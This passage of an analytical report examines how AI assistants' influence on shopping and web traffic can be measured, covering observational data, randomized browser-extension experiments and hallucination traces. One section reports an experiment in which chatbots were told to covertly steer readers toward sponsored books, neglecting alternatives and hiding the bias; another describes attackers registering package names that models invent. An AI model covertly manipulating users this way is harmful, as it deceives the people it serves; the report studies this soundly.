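Conversion rate can also understate an assistant's influence. If an assistant introduces 1,000 people to a shop they would never have found, and 10 of them buy something they would not otherwise have bought, it has caused 10 orders, but its conversion rate is only 1%. A shop that ranked its sources by conversion rate would put this assistant below the one that caused no orders.

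The same doubt applies to larger orders. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) reports a survey in which people who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average. They may have had bigger budgets to begin with, in which case the assistant would get credit for money they already meant to spend.

### What sellers' own data add

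A seller that runs its own shopping assistant has the conversations and the orders in one database. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, in the summer of 2025. About 1.9 million of them (6.1%) had tried Wendao, Ctrip's built-in assistant.

Among people aged 50 and over, 10.7% had tried Wendao, compared with 4.6% of those under 24. Women were slightly more likely to have tried it than men. Its users were mostly not the young men often described as early adopters of AI. People who had tried Wendao differed most clearly from those who hadn't in how much they used Ctrip.

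| | Had tried Wendao | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes logged in | 797 | 355 |
| Searches | 150 | 67 |

Using only age, sex and similar details, a statistical model ranked a random Wendao user as more likely to use the assistant than a random non-user 63.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding people's activity on the platform raised this to 96.2%. Yan and colleagues caution that heavy users of the platform also see the assistant's button more often. The activity records also include the period after people first tried Wendao, so the assistant itself may have caused some of the activity. Either way, a simple comparison of users' and non-users' spending would attribute to Wendao some spending that reflects the existing habits of Ctrip's most active customers.

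Yan and colleagues grouped logins into "journeys", starting a new one after a break of at least 48 hours or, in some cases, after an order. The median chat came 47% of the way through a journey, the median hotel search 55% and the median order 88%. People thus mostly used the assistant while they were still looking, so it could have affected their choice. The most common requests (42%) were about attractions, which are harder to find with keywords than a hotel in a known city.

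| Pattern of use | Share of journeys with a chat | Journeys with an order |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, no hotel search | 42% | 18% |
| Chat and search interleaved | 31% | 43% |
| All chat before search | 15% | 39% |
| All chat after search | 12% | 31% |

Mixing chat with search does not necessarily make people buy. The median interleaved journey lasted 95 hours and contained 150 hotel searches, compared with about 52 hours and 21 to 24 searches in the other two groups that used both chat and search. People who put in that much work are probably serious about a trip. A longer journey also gives people more chances to alternate between chat and search.

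Randomized trials avoid this problem. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven field experiments at a large international online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. In one, the retailer gave randomly chosen customers a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, while the others had no live help. The chatbot raised sales by up to 16.3%. Because of the random assignment, this figure estimates the chatbot's influence directly, whereas Adobe's 90% compares people who chose how they reached a shop.

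Across the experiments, sales rose mainly because more people bought something, with little change in how much each buyer spent. Returns did not increase and ratings did not fall, which is some evidence that AI was not leading people to buy things they regretted. Generative AI also raised sales by around 2–3% when the retailer used it to interpret searches and write product descriptions, but had no detectable effect on sales when the retailer used it in advertising.

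New and less active customers responded most, whereas at Ctrip the heaviest users were the most likely to try the assistant. The companies differ, but together the studies suggest that the people who use a shopping assistant most may not be those whose purchases it changes most.

The 16.3% comes from comparing a chatbot with no help at all, and a human salesperson might have done as well. It also measures total sales, so it can't show whether the chatbot moved customers from one product to another. Customers might otherwise have placed some of the extra orders with other shops. One of the researchers was an employee of the retailer during the project, and two were consultants.

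### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and by August had added automated bidding, in which software sets an advertiser's bid for each placement, Search Engine Land reported. Every ChatGPT link in Kaiser and Schulze's data was unpaid, but visits from ChatGPT since early 2026 may have begun with an advertisement. A shop that doesn't label paid links separately will mix paid and unpaid visits in its records.

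Bidding software can also increase selection. If an advertiser instructs it to get as many orders as possible for a fixed budget, it will tend to favor people who are close to buying, including some who would have bought anyway. An advertiser who knew only the number of clicks and subsequent orders couldn't tell these people from those the advertisement persuaded. To estimate how many orders the advertisement caused, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random group of eligible users and let the advertiser compare both groups' orders, much as researchers do in experiments with sponsored products.

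### Orders that agents place

An AI agent can also make the purchase by filling the cart, entering the address and paying. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but only about one Black Friday order in 6,150 came from an agent in 2026. The article appears to have been published first on No Hacks, Manic's own site, and then in Search Engine Journal. Lack of trust is one likely reason so few orders come from agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for a shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

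Figures from the payment company Stripe suggest a similarly small share. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports, citing the New York Times, that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days of 2025, so agents accounted for at most about one dollar in 2,000 if the total did not shrink. Agents' share of orders would be even lower if their orders are larger than other orders. On Forter's network, agents' orders averaged $218 and direct purchases $98, and applying that ratio to Stripe's figures gives roughly one order in 4,400.

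Forter also found 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season, but the multiple is large mostly because there were so few agent orders then. Meta introduced its Muse agent only in September 2026. In the last week of November, Muse placed 53% of the agent orders Forter detected, xAI's Grok placed 19%, and ChatGPT placed 18%.

When an agent buys, the shop's log records the agent's choice directly, without a gap of several days in which a person might remember a name, search for it or change their mind. If an agent began to favor one watchmaker, the change could appear in orders within hours.

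However, the log doesn't include what the customer asked for. The same order can come from "Buy me a Garmin Forerunner," where the agent decides little beyond the shop, or from "buy me a good running watch for under $300," where it decides nearly everything. The agent's influence is still the difference between what the customer bought and what they would have bought without it.

An agent may also choose a shop because it can't use the others. ChatGPT's built-in checkout works only in shops that support OpenAI's protocol for agent purchases. Muse and Grok instead use a shop's ordinary web pages. In the week of November 23, agents placed 80% of their orders on Forter's network this way. Many shops block such automated visitors, and Forter, which sells a way of telling them apart, advises shops to stop blocking them indiscriminately. If Polar's shop blocks Muse and Garmin's does not, Muse will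 buy more Garmin watches even if it has no preference between the brands.

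## Randomized experiments on the power to steer

Measuring how much a recommendation increases searches and visits requires estimating what people would have done without it. Researchers can avoid most of that guesswork by randomly assigning what each person sees. The clearest published experiments of this kind on products in everyday use involve search engines, but their methods could also work for assistants.

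### Performative power

*Performative power* is the largest average change in people's behavior that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm within a stated set of options. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed it as a tool for competition law. Regulators normally have to define a market before they can decide who dominates it, which is difficult for a platform that serves users, advertisers and content creators at once. Performative power needs only an estimate of how people respond to a change:

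$$P=\sup_{a\in A}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[d\big(Y_i,\,Y_i(a)\big)\big]$$

- $N$ is the number of people in the population, and $i$ is one of them.
- $A$ is the set of changes the platform could make, and $a$ is one of them.
- $Y_i$ is what person $i$ does now, and $Y_i(a)$ is what the same person would do after change $a$.
- $d$ measures how far apart the two behaviors are.
- $\mathbb E$ averages over chance, since the same person might act differently on another day.
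- $\sup$ picks out the change with the largest average effect.

In the example from the start, 12 of 100 people visited an invented brand's website after an assistant recommended it. Nine would have visited without an answer, and 5 if the assistant had recommended a rival. $Y_i$ is 1 if person $i$ visits and 0 otherwise. If the provider's two options are to withhold the answer or to recommend the rival, and neither would lead anyone new to visit, the average changes in $Y_i$ are 0.03 and 0.07. Performative power is the larger number, 0.07.

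The result depends on which options the investigator includes. For example, a provider could tell users that the brand had gone bankrupt, which would have a larger effect but would tell us little about changes the provider might plausibly make. Performative power measures what a company could do, so a provider could have a great deal of it without ever having favored anyone.

In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, a monopolist has the most power, especially if it can treat each user differently. Two companies that offer perfect substitutes may have none, because users can leave.

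### Why one experiment gives a lower bound

Researchers can't test every option in $A$, but testing one gives a lower bound on a platform's power, because the largest effect can't be smaller than the effect of the one they test.

An experiment also tends to understate the effect of that one option. Suppose that leaving Garmin out of an answer stops 6 people in 100 from visiting its site and leads 2 others to visit who had been put off by the description. The change has altered what 8 people do, but an experiment that compares two groups finds only the net difference of 4. In symbols, for an outcome that is a single number,

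$$P\;\ge\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\,\big|Y_i-Y_i(a)\big|\;\ge\;\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E[Y_i]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E[Y_i(a)]\right|.$$

A randomized experiment estimates the right-hand side. The estimate has sampling error, so a cautious investigator would use the lower end of its confidence interval.

### Reordering Google's results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) was the first study to measure performative power on a real platform. The researchers built Powermeter, a Chrome extension that rearranges search results without the search engine's help.

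When a participant searches on Google or Bing, Powermeter hides the page before it appears, picks an arrangement at random, moves or removes the relevant items, but never adds any, and then reveals the page. This takes about 40 milliseconds, too little for people to notice. Powermeter stores the arrangement it chose for each person and query, so the results stay the same when someone reloads the page. It sends the researchers the position of each click, but not the query or the website.

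The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants and recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. The researchers kept 45,625 clicks after discarding those from each person's first four days, when people might still be thinking about the study, and those for which the software couldn't reliably identify the items on the page.

On Google, the first ordinary result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when Powermeter swapped it with the second. This is a 44% drop, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 42%. Powermeter also removed advertisements and shopping boxes from a random selection of the pages that had them, to measure their effect.

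| Change to the page | Fall in clicks on the first ordinary result |
|---|---|
| **All Google searches** | |
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | Just over 60% |
| **Searches with a shopping box** | |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, ads and shopping box added | 66% |

The often-quoted 66% therefore reflects both a lower position and the presence of ads and boxes. It is also less certain than the 44% for all searches, because only 3.2% of the clicks, about 1,500 split among seven arrangements, came from pages with a shopping box.

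Whichever result Powermeter put first got the most clicks, which wouldn't happen if people clicked only according to fixed preferences. Relevance mattered too, since the result Google had ranked first got more clicks at the top than other results did when they were moved there.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited people they knew or could reach by email, so the participants don't represent the public. But the effect they found for a two-place drop was similar to one the European Commission had reported for the United Kingdom.

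### The Google Shopping case

The Commission had collected that evidence for its case against Google over its treatment of rival price-comparison services. Google had moved those services down in its results, often by several places, and put its own service in prominent boxes. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had argued, among other things, that the Commission's analysis of clicks had methodological errors. Powermeter tests milder versions of the same two changes under random assignment.

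Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work through an example of how a regulator could use the numbers. Suppose a comparison site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, which is close to the highest share in the Commission's decision. Suppose also that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect on the top two is four-fifths of the 66% for the first. Google could then redirect

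$$0.8\times0.7\times(0.8\times0.66)\approx 0.30,$$

or about 30% of the site's referrals. The 70% and the four-fifths are assumptions for illustration. The calculation also assumes that people who no longer click on Google don't reach the site some other way.

That last assumption would be a much bigger problem for an assistant. Google's share of a site's visitors is easy to find in web traffic data. But Similarweb found that most visits after a ChatGPT recommendation came through search or a typed address, so referral data doesn't show an assistant's share of a site's traffic. An experiment on an assistant would have to track people's visits to the site by every route.

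### Hiding Google's AI summaries

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) used a similar extension to measure the effect of Google's AI Overviews. The 1,065 participants were Americans who used Chrome as their only browser. For two weeks in January and February 2026, the extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them and hid the Overviews from 374, moving the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

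About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. On those searches, people who saw it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary links to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for those whose extension hid it. A June revision changed the averages to 0.37 and 0.62, according to PPC Land. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports, based on the revised data, that Overviews reduce these clicks by 39.8%.

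That figure is how much showing Overviews reduced clicks. Hiding them increased clicks by a larger percentage, about 68%, because the same difference is divided by the lower click rate (0.25 ÷ 0.37). Neither figure applies to Google searches as a whole. Across all searches in the April draft, including those without an Overview, people who could see Overviews clicked about 19% less (0.52 compared with 0.64).

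| On searches that triggered an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary results, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads, per search (April draft) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Searches that didn't trigger an Overview provide a check on the method, because the extension didn't change those pages. Clicks there barely differed between the groups. More than 95% of participants in both groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so the results probably don't reflect people reacting to the experiment.

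The extra clicks went mostly to the results at the top of the page. Almost all of the effect came from searches where the Overview was also at the top, but Google chose the position, so this may reflect the kind of question people asked. PPC Land reports a clear effect for searches seeking information, but no statistically clear effect for the small groups of searches aimed at a purchase or a particular site. Even so, the headline figure is a poor guide to how AI summaries affect shopping.

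In terms of performative power, the experiment shows that Google can change outgoing traffic by at least about 0.25 clicks per search when an Overview appears. This is mainly power over how many people leave Google for other websites. The experiment shows much less about Google's ability to move them from one website to another.

### Did users lose anything?

Both groups gave Google similar ratings for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding information. The survey was sensitive enough to detect a large difference, since people in AI Mode gave ratings about a point lower on a five-point scale. But it could have missed a small benefit, because an Overview that saves someone a minute may not change their opinion of Google.

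Radsch (2026) goes further in *No Cure Without Evidence* and argues that the Overviews give users nothing. She recalls that in September 2025 an American judge refused to let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI products and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". She thinks the experiment now gives regulators in Europe, Britain and Brazil that evidence. The experiment is good evidence of lost clicks, but Agarwal and Sen themselves point out in a ProMarket article that it doesn't establish an antitrust violation.

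*Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) summarizes a second preregistered experiment, by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues, with 1,100 people. Removing Google's AI features raised the rate of clicks to outside sites by 8.8 percentage points, and giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. The AI Mode group's use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points, which fits the theory that outside options limit a platform's power. The evidence on AI Mode is much weaker, though, because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who remained were probably the ones who disliked AI Mode least.

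Large changes are therefore hard to study this way. A Bing experiment in the Google Shopping investigation ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. Extensions work best for small changes that people tolerate, which is another reason to treat their results as lower bounds.

### How wrong was the observational evidence?

Before these experiments, much of the debate relied on a Pew Research Center study of Americans' browsing in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which appears to use the same data from 900 adults, describes the pattern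 as an association.

According to PPC Land, Google objected that Pew's set of searches was skewed. The objection has some merit, because Google decides which searches get a summary. Someone who asks how tall a mountain is, for example, may not need a website even without a summary.

The April data from Agarwal and Sen make it possible to see how much this matters. Among people who used Google as normal, 28% of searches with an Overview led to a click on an outside site, compared with 50% of searches without one. When the extension hid the Overview, the figure for the same kind of search was 46%. The gap that an observer would have seen therefore breaks down as

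$$50-28=(46-28)+(50-46)=18+4,$$

with 18 points caused by the Overview and 4 from differences between the searches, or chance. So a comparison like Pew's would have been only slightly misleading here, but nobody could have known that without the experiment. There is also no reason to expect the same luck with assistants' recommendations, which depend much more closely on what each person wants.

### A chatbot with books to promote

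In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report two experiments on steering in conversation. They asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

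Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, a book's popularity can't explain the results. If promotion had no effect, people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time, whatever their tastes.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
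| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the basic persuasion group, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favored. The very low scores for the search page and the neutral chatbot are less worrying, because there was little influence to notice.

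Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots steered people partly by neglecting the alternatives. On average, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about others, and they often added doubts or caveats when describing unsponsored books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more of this. The researchers didn't randomize the tactics, though, so they can't say how much each contributed.

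The labels clearly didn't stop the chatbot from steering people, but they may have reduced the effect. The 5.7-point reduction isn't statistically significant, and a rough 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart, in separate studies, so random assignment doesn't fully rule out other differences between them.

Position had much less effect here than in the Powermeter experiment. One likely reason is that a click on a search result is quick and easy to undo, while these participants made a single choice of what to read. The contrast suggests that how an assistant describes brands can influence people more than the order in which it lists them, so an investigator who checks only the order could miss the larger effect.

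Switching from neutral descriptions to persuasion changed the choices of at least 34 people in 100. This effect is very large, but it may not carry over to expensive purchases, because participants were choosing a free book and most later gave it up for a dollar. The models were following the researchers' instructions, so the experiment shows that models can steer people but doesn't test whether any public assistant does.

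### What an extension could change in an assistant

No published experiment appears to have randomly altered a public assistant's answers while people went about their ordinary lives. An extension like Powermeter could do part of this on an assistant's website.

Links would be the easiest place to start. Referral counts couldn't show whether the brand links that ChatGPT added in May 2026 brought new visitors or only changed the route that people took. An extension could settle this by turning the links back into plain text for a random half of cases and recording all visits to the brand's site over the following week. Here is an invented result for 1,000 recommendations in each half:

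| | Visits through the link | Visits by other routes | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links left in place | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Links removed | 0 | 65 | 65 |

Counting referrals would attribute 40 visits to the links. In this example, the links caused only 5, and the other 35 would have happened by another route.

An extension could also randomly remove a brand from a list of recommendations. If the assistant named Garmin, for example, the extension would first record this and then decide at random whether to show or hide the name. Runners who had read a review of Garmin before asking ChatGPT for a watch would be equally common in both groups, so they would not bias the comparison. The extension should keep the same decision for each person and brand throughout the study, so that a name hidden from someone on Monday does not appear on Tuesday.

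The experiment would need more data than the studies of clicks. In their registration, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, estimated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. Visits to a particular brand are much rarer. Suppose that the rates Iannelli and Ai found, 5.5% with a recommendation and 3.1% without one, are correct. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need

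$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.055(1-0.055)+0.031(1-0.031)\big]}{(0.055-0.031)^2}\approx 1{,}100$$

independent recommendations. If half of that lift came from interests that people already had, so that 4.3% would have visited without the recommendation, the number rises to about 5,100.

### What only the provider can randomize

Powermeter rearranges a page that is already complete. An assistant's answer usually appears a few words at a time, so an extension would have to hold it back or edit it as it arrives. The extension could reverse a simple list, but not a paragraph that calls one watch "cheaper than the Garmin above", because the Garmin would no longer be above it.

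A greater difficulty is that the extension changes what the user sees but leaves the original answer in the model's context. If the extension hides Garmin and the user asks which watch has the best maps, the model may still name the Garmin. Researchers could have the extension add instructions to the user's prompt, but they would then be studying an assistant they had instructed, and the added text could affect later conversations.

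| Change | Browser extension | Researchers' own chatbot | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove links but keep the names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hide a brand in one answer | Yes, if the text still makes sense | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a brand out of the whole conversation | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Change how warmly the answer describes a brand | Not without rewriting the text | Yes | Yes |
| Change the model behind the public product | No | No | Yes |
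| Reach people who use the phone app | No | No | Yes |

Researchers who use their own chatbot control the whole conversation, as Salvi and colleagues did. But their chatbot lacks whatever the public assistant has stored about the participants.

Only the provider can randomize the public product, including the instructions it gives the model and the sources the model searches. It could also test steering more cleanly than an extension can. When two watches suit a request about equally well, the provider could have the model recommend one at random and describe it accurately. An extension that just swapped the two names would attach one watch's features to the other. The provider also has far more ways to steer users, so the lower bound from an extension experiment may be well below the provider's actual power.

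Websites can also estimate how many clicks AI features send them by opting out of those features. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a site that did this with Google. The site's opt-out wasn't randomized, so its traffic might have changed anyway. A company with many similar pages could get a better estimate by opting out a random half of them, if the opt-out controls allow it.

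### Altering advice without telling people

The search experiments handled consent differently. Powermeter's website told participants the purpose of the study. Agarwal and Sen obtained approval from a university ethics board and informed consent from participants, but hardly any participants noticed what the extension was doing. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and told them afterward which books the chatbot had promoted.

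Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. After that disclosure, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group but barely changed in the group that used the search page. Some people evidently value a choice less after they learn that a chatbot was trying to persuade them.

Hiding a link to a watchmaker is a small intrusion, but hiding one of three medicines or a warning about a recalled car seat could injure someone. Researchers could limit a study to low-cost purchases and leave any answer that mentions safety, health or debt unchanged. They could also only remove text, since an answer with a missing option is usually less harmful than one with an invented claim.

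The experiment can work even if participants know part of its design. Researchers could tell them that the extension will sometimes leave a product or a link out of shopping answers, without saying when, and show them the original answers at the end. Participants might then check more sources than usual, which would make the assistant look less influential than it is. That bias seems acceptable for the sake of honest consent, particularly when the aim is a lower bound on the assistant's influence.

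An experiment also affects companies that never agreed to take part. With a thousand participants, Garmin would lose a handful of visitors at most. But if the 2.4-point lift is right, Garmin could lose about 24,000 visitors in a week if a provider hid the brand from a million people who would otherwise have seen it recommended. Choosing at random between similar brands would spread the losses more fairly, and a provider could reduce them by stopping as soon as it had enough data.

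## Assistant errors that leave recognizable traces

An assistant's influence is easiest to measure when the assistant sends people to something that doesn't exist or that no other source mentions. Hardly anyone would have gone there without the assistant's answer, so nearly every visit can be attributed to the assistant.

If $A$ people arrive and $B$ of them would have come anyway, the share of arrivals that the assistant caused is

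$$1-\frac{B}{A}.$$

Iannelli and Ai's estimates imply that recommendations caused 44% of visits to the recommended brands' sites. If the true baseline, meaning the visits that would have happened anyway, were twice their estimate, the recommendations would have reduced visits. By contrast, if 100 people ask a library for a letter that an assistant invented, and one of them would have asked for it anyway, the assistant caused 99% of the requests. Doubling that baseline lowers the share only to 98%.

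The library still can't tell how likely people are to act on such an answer, because it doesn't know how many others saw the reference and ignored it. The near-zero baseline also applies only to requests for the invented item itself. Someone who asks for an invented letter might have visited the library that week anyway to look for a real one.

### Features that companies never offered

In early 2023, OpenCage, a company that converts addresses into map coordinates, noticed that new customers were naming ChatGPT on its sign-up form as the way they had heard of it. Many of them made a handful of requests and then stopped. When the company asked why, a few said the service didn't work. ChatGPT had been telling people that OpenCage could find a mobile phone's location from its number, and had been supplying code to do it. OpenCage has never offered this and has no way to do it.

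The baseline in this case was small but not zero, because misleading YouTube tutorials had already made the same claim and brought in a handful of frustrated customers. OpenCage suspects that ChatGPT learned the claim from these tutorials. The company says ChatGPT's effect was "several orders of magnitude" larger than theirs, which would mean thousands of people. That may be an exaggeration, since OpenCage gives no count and describes a steady flow of sign-ups with support requests every day.

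Soundslice is a music website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation people can play back. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025), a co-founder of the company, describes finding screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the site's error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary typed characters, which Soundslice had never supported. He was puzzled for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and saw it tell people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature there. The company then added support for ASCII tablature.

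Soundslice hasn't published a count either, but the cause of the uploads is unusually clear because they were pictures of ChatGPT's answers. The uploads don't show whether ChatGPT drew these people away from another music site, where some of them might otherwise have gone to hear the same tune.

### Records and references

Archives receive requests for documents that assistants have made up. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in its *Important notice*, which Library Learning Space (2026) dates to December 2025, that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. It adds that a missing record doesn't mean the ICRC is withholding information.

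*AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* (Vergano) reports the Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of those questions cite invented material, so the 15% isn't a measure of errors. Staff also find it hard to prove that a unique document doesn't exist. Long before ChatGPT, archives received requests for documents they couldn't find, because a citation was incomplete or another institution held the document.

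When ordinary mistakes are common, researchers can measure their usual rate and look for a rise above it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched several databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers and calculated the share they couldn't match. Until late 2022 this share was fairly stable, and the failed matches came mostly from formatting problems and works missing from the databases. The share then rose, and they treated the excess as references that language models had invented.

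By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in biology preprints to 1.91% in a collection of working papers from the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports their explanation.

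A separate analysis led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University looked for individual fabrications in articles indexed by PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives these rates:

| Period | Papers citing a work that doesn't exist |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
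| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ. In Zhao and colleagues' sample of biomedical journal articles, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.4 percentage points, more than six times Topaz's 2025 rate of about 0.2%. Some of Zhao's additional unmatched references may be real works that have become harder to match, or Topaz's team may have missed many fabrications.

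Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for scholarly works, has records that could provide a check. It counts clicks on identifiers that lead nowhere and sends publishers monthly reports. A rise in failed clicks could come from people following invented references, although mistyped identifiers fail too.

### Web addresses

Assistants also link to pages that don't exist. Law (2025), in *New Study*, used web analytics data from Ahrefs, a marketing software company, to find addresses that people had visited from an assistant or from Google. He counted a page as missing if its title contained "404", the standard code for a missing page, or "not found".

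| Source of the visit | Different addresses visited | Apparently missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8.3 million | 1.01% |
| Claude | 95,000 | 0.58% |
| Gemini | 351,000 | 0.21% |
| Google Search | 629 million | 0.15% |

If Google's 0.15% is the right baseline, it leaves about 85% of the missing addresses visited from ChatGPT unexplained. Not all of those are invented, because a model may reproduce the address of a page that has since been deleted. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter test. When a server returns a "not found" error, the researchers look for old copies of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If they find none, they call the address only "likely" invented, since no archive is complete.

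Law counted addresses, so his figures don't show how many people followed them. Deda (2025), in *ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links*, reports that ChatGPT sent visitors to about 70 nonexistent addresses on SE Ranking's site in three months. Most received one to three visits, though a few received more than 20. One of the most visited invented pages on Ahrefs's site is for the blog's newsletter. Ahrefs does have a newsletter, so some of those visitors might have found the real page without ChatGPT.

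Invented addresses could also help estimate the share of clicks from assistants that reach a website without a referrer or tag. Suppose ChatGPT is the only source of an address, and 60 of the 100 people who open it arrive with a ChatGPT referrer or tag. The other 40 must have got the address from ChatGPT too, directly or through someone else, so the site's usual count of ChatGPT visits may be missing a similar share. The site would have to exclude automated visits and any address that other websites link to. About 20 of SE Ranking's 70 addresses had such links.

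### Software packages

Programmers often build software from packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. Language models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and anyone, including an attacker, can then register those names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models produced 104 of the same invented names. About 1% of the invented names were registered as real packages within six months.

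Once someone registers an empty package under such a name, the registry's download counter shows how often people or programs try to install it. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, registered a name that several models had repeatedly invented. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and says that he used a second dummy package to identify downloads by automatic scanners. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and says it isn't clear whether generated code led to them. The name also belonged to a real tool that is installed with a different command, so some programmers could have guessed the package name without a model's help.

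*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a smaller case with a better baseline. In January 2026, Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered an invented package name that he had found in 237 online code collections. He traced it to a single set of AI-written instructions for AI agents, which people had copied without checking. He says an unused package normally gets 60 to 100 automatic downloads on its first day and none afterward. This one got about 74 on the first day and 12 over the next five days. He attributes those 12 to agents following the instructions, so they are evidence of how software handles an invented name, but weak evidence of people's choices.

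Unpublished package names can also attract heavy traffic for reasons other than assistant errors. Aikido registered 14 names that appeared in programmers' documentation and scripts but that nobody had ever published as packages. They drew 121,539 downloads in six months. An investigator therefore has to check that nobody else mentions a name before assuming that its baseline is near zero.

### ChatGPT's goblins

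In late 2025 ChatGPT began mentioning goblins in answers that had nothing to do with fantasy, usually as metaphors. People search for goblins even when no assistant mentions them, so the baseline for those searches isn't zero.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company noticed ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to check the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

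After the release of GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed many more creatures, and OpenAI investigated again. It found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins per response as the others:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78.$$

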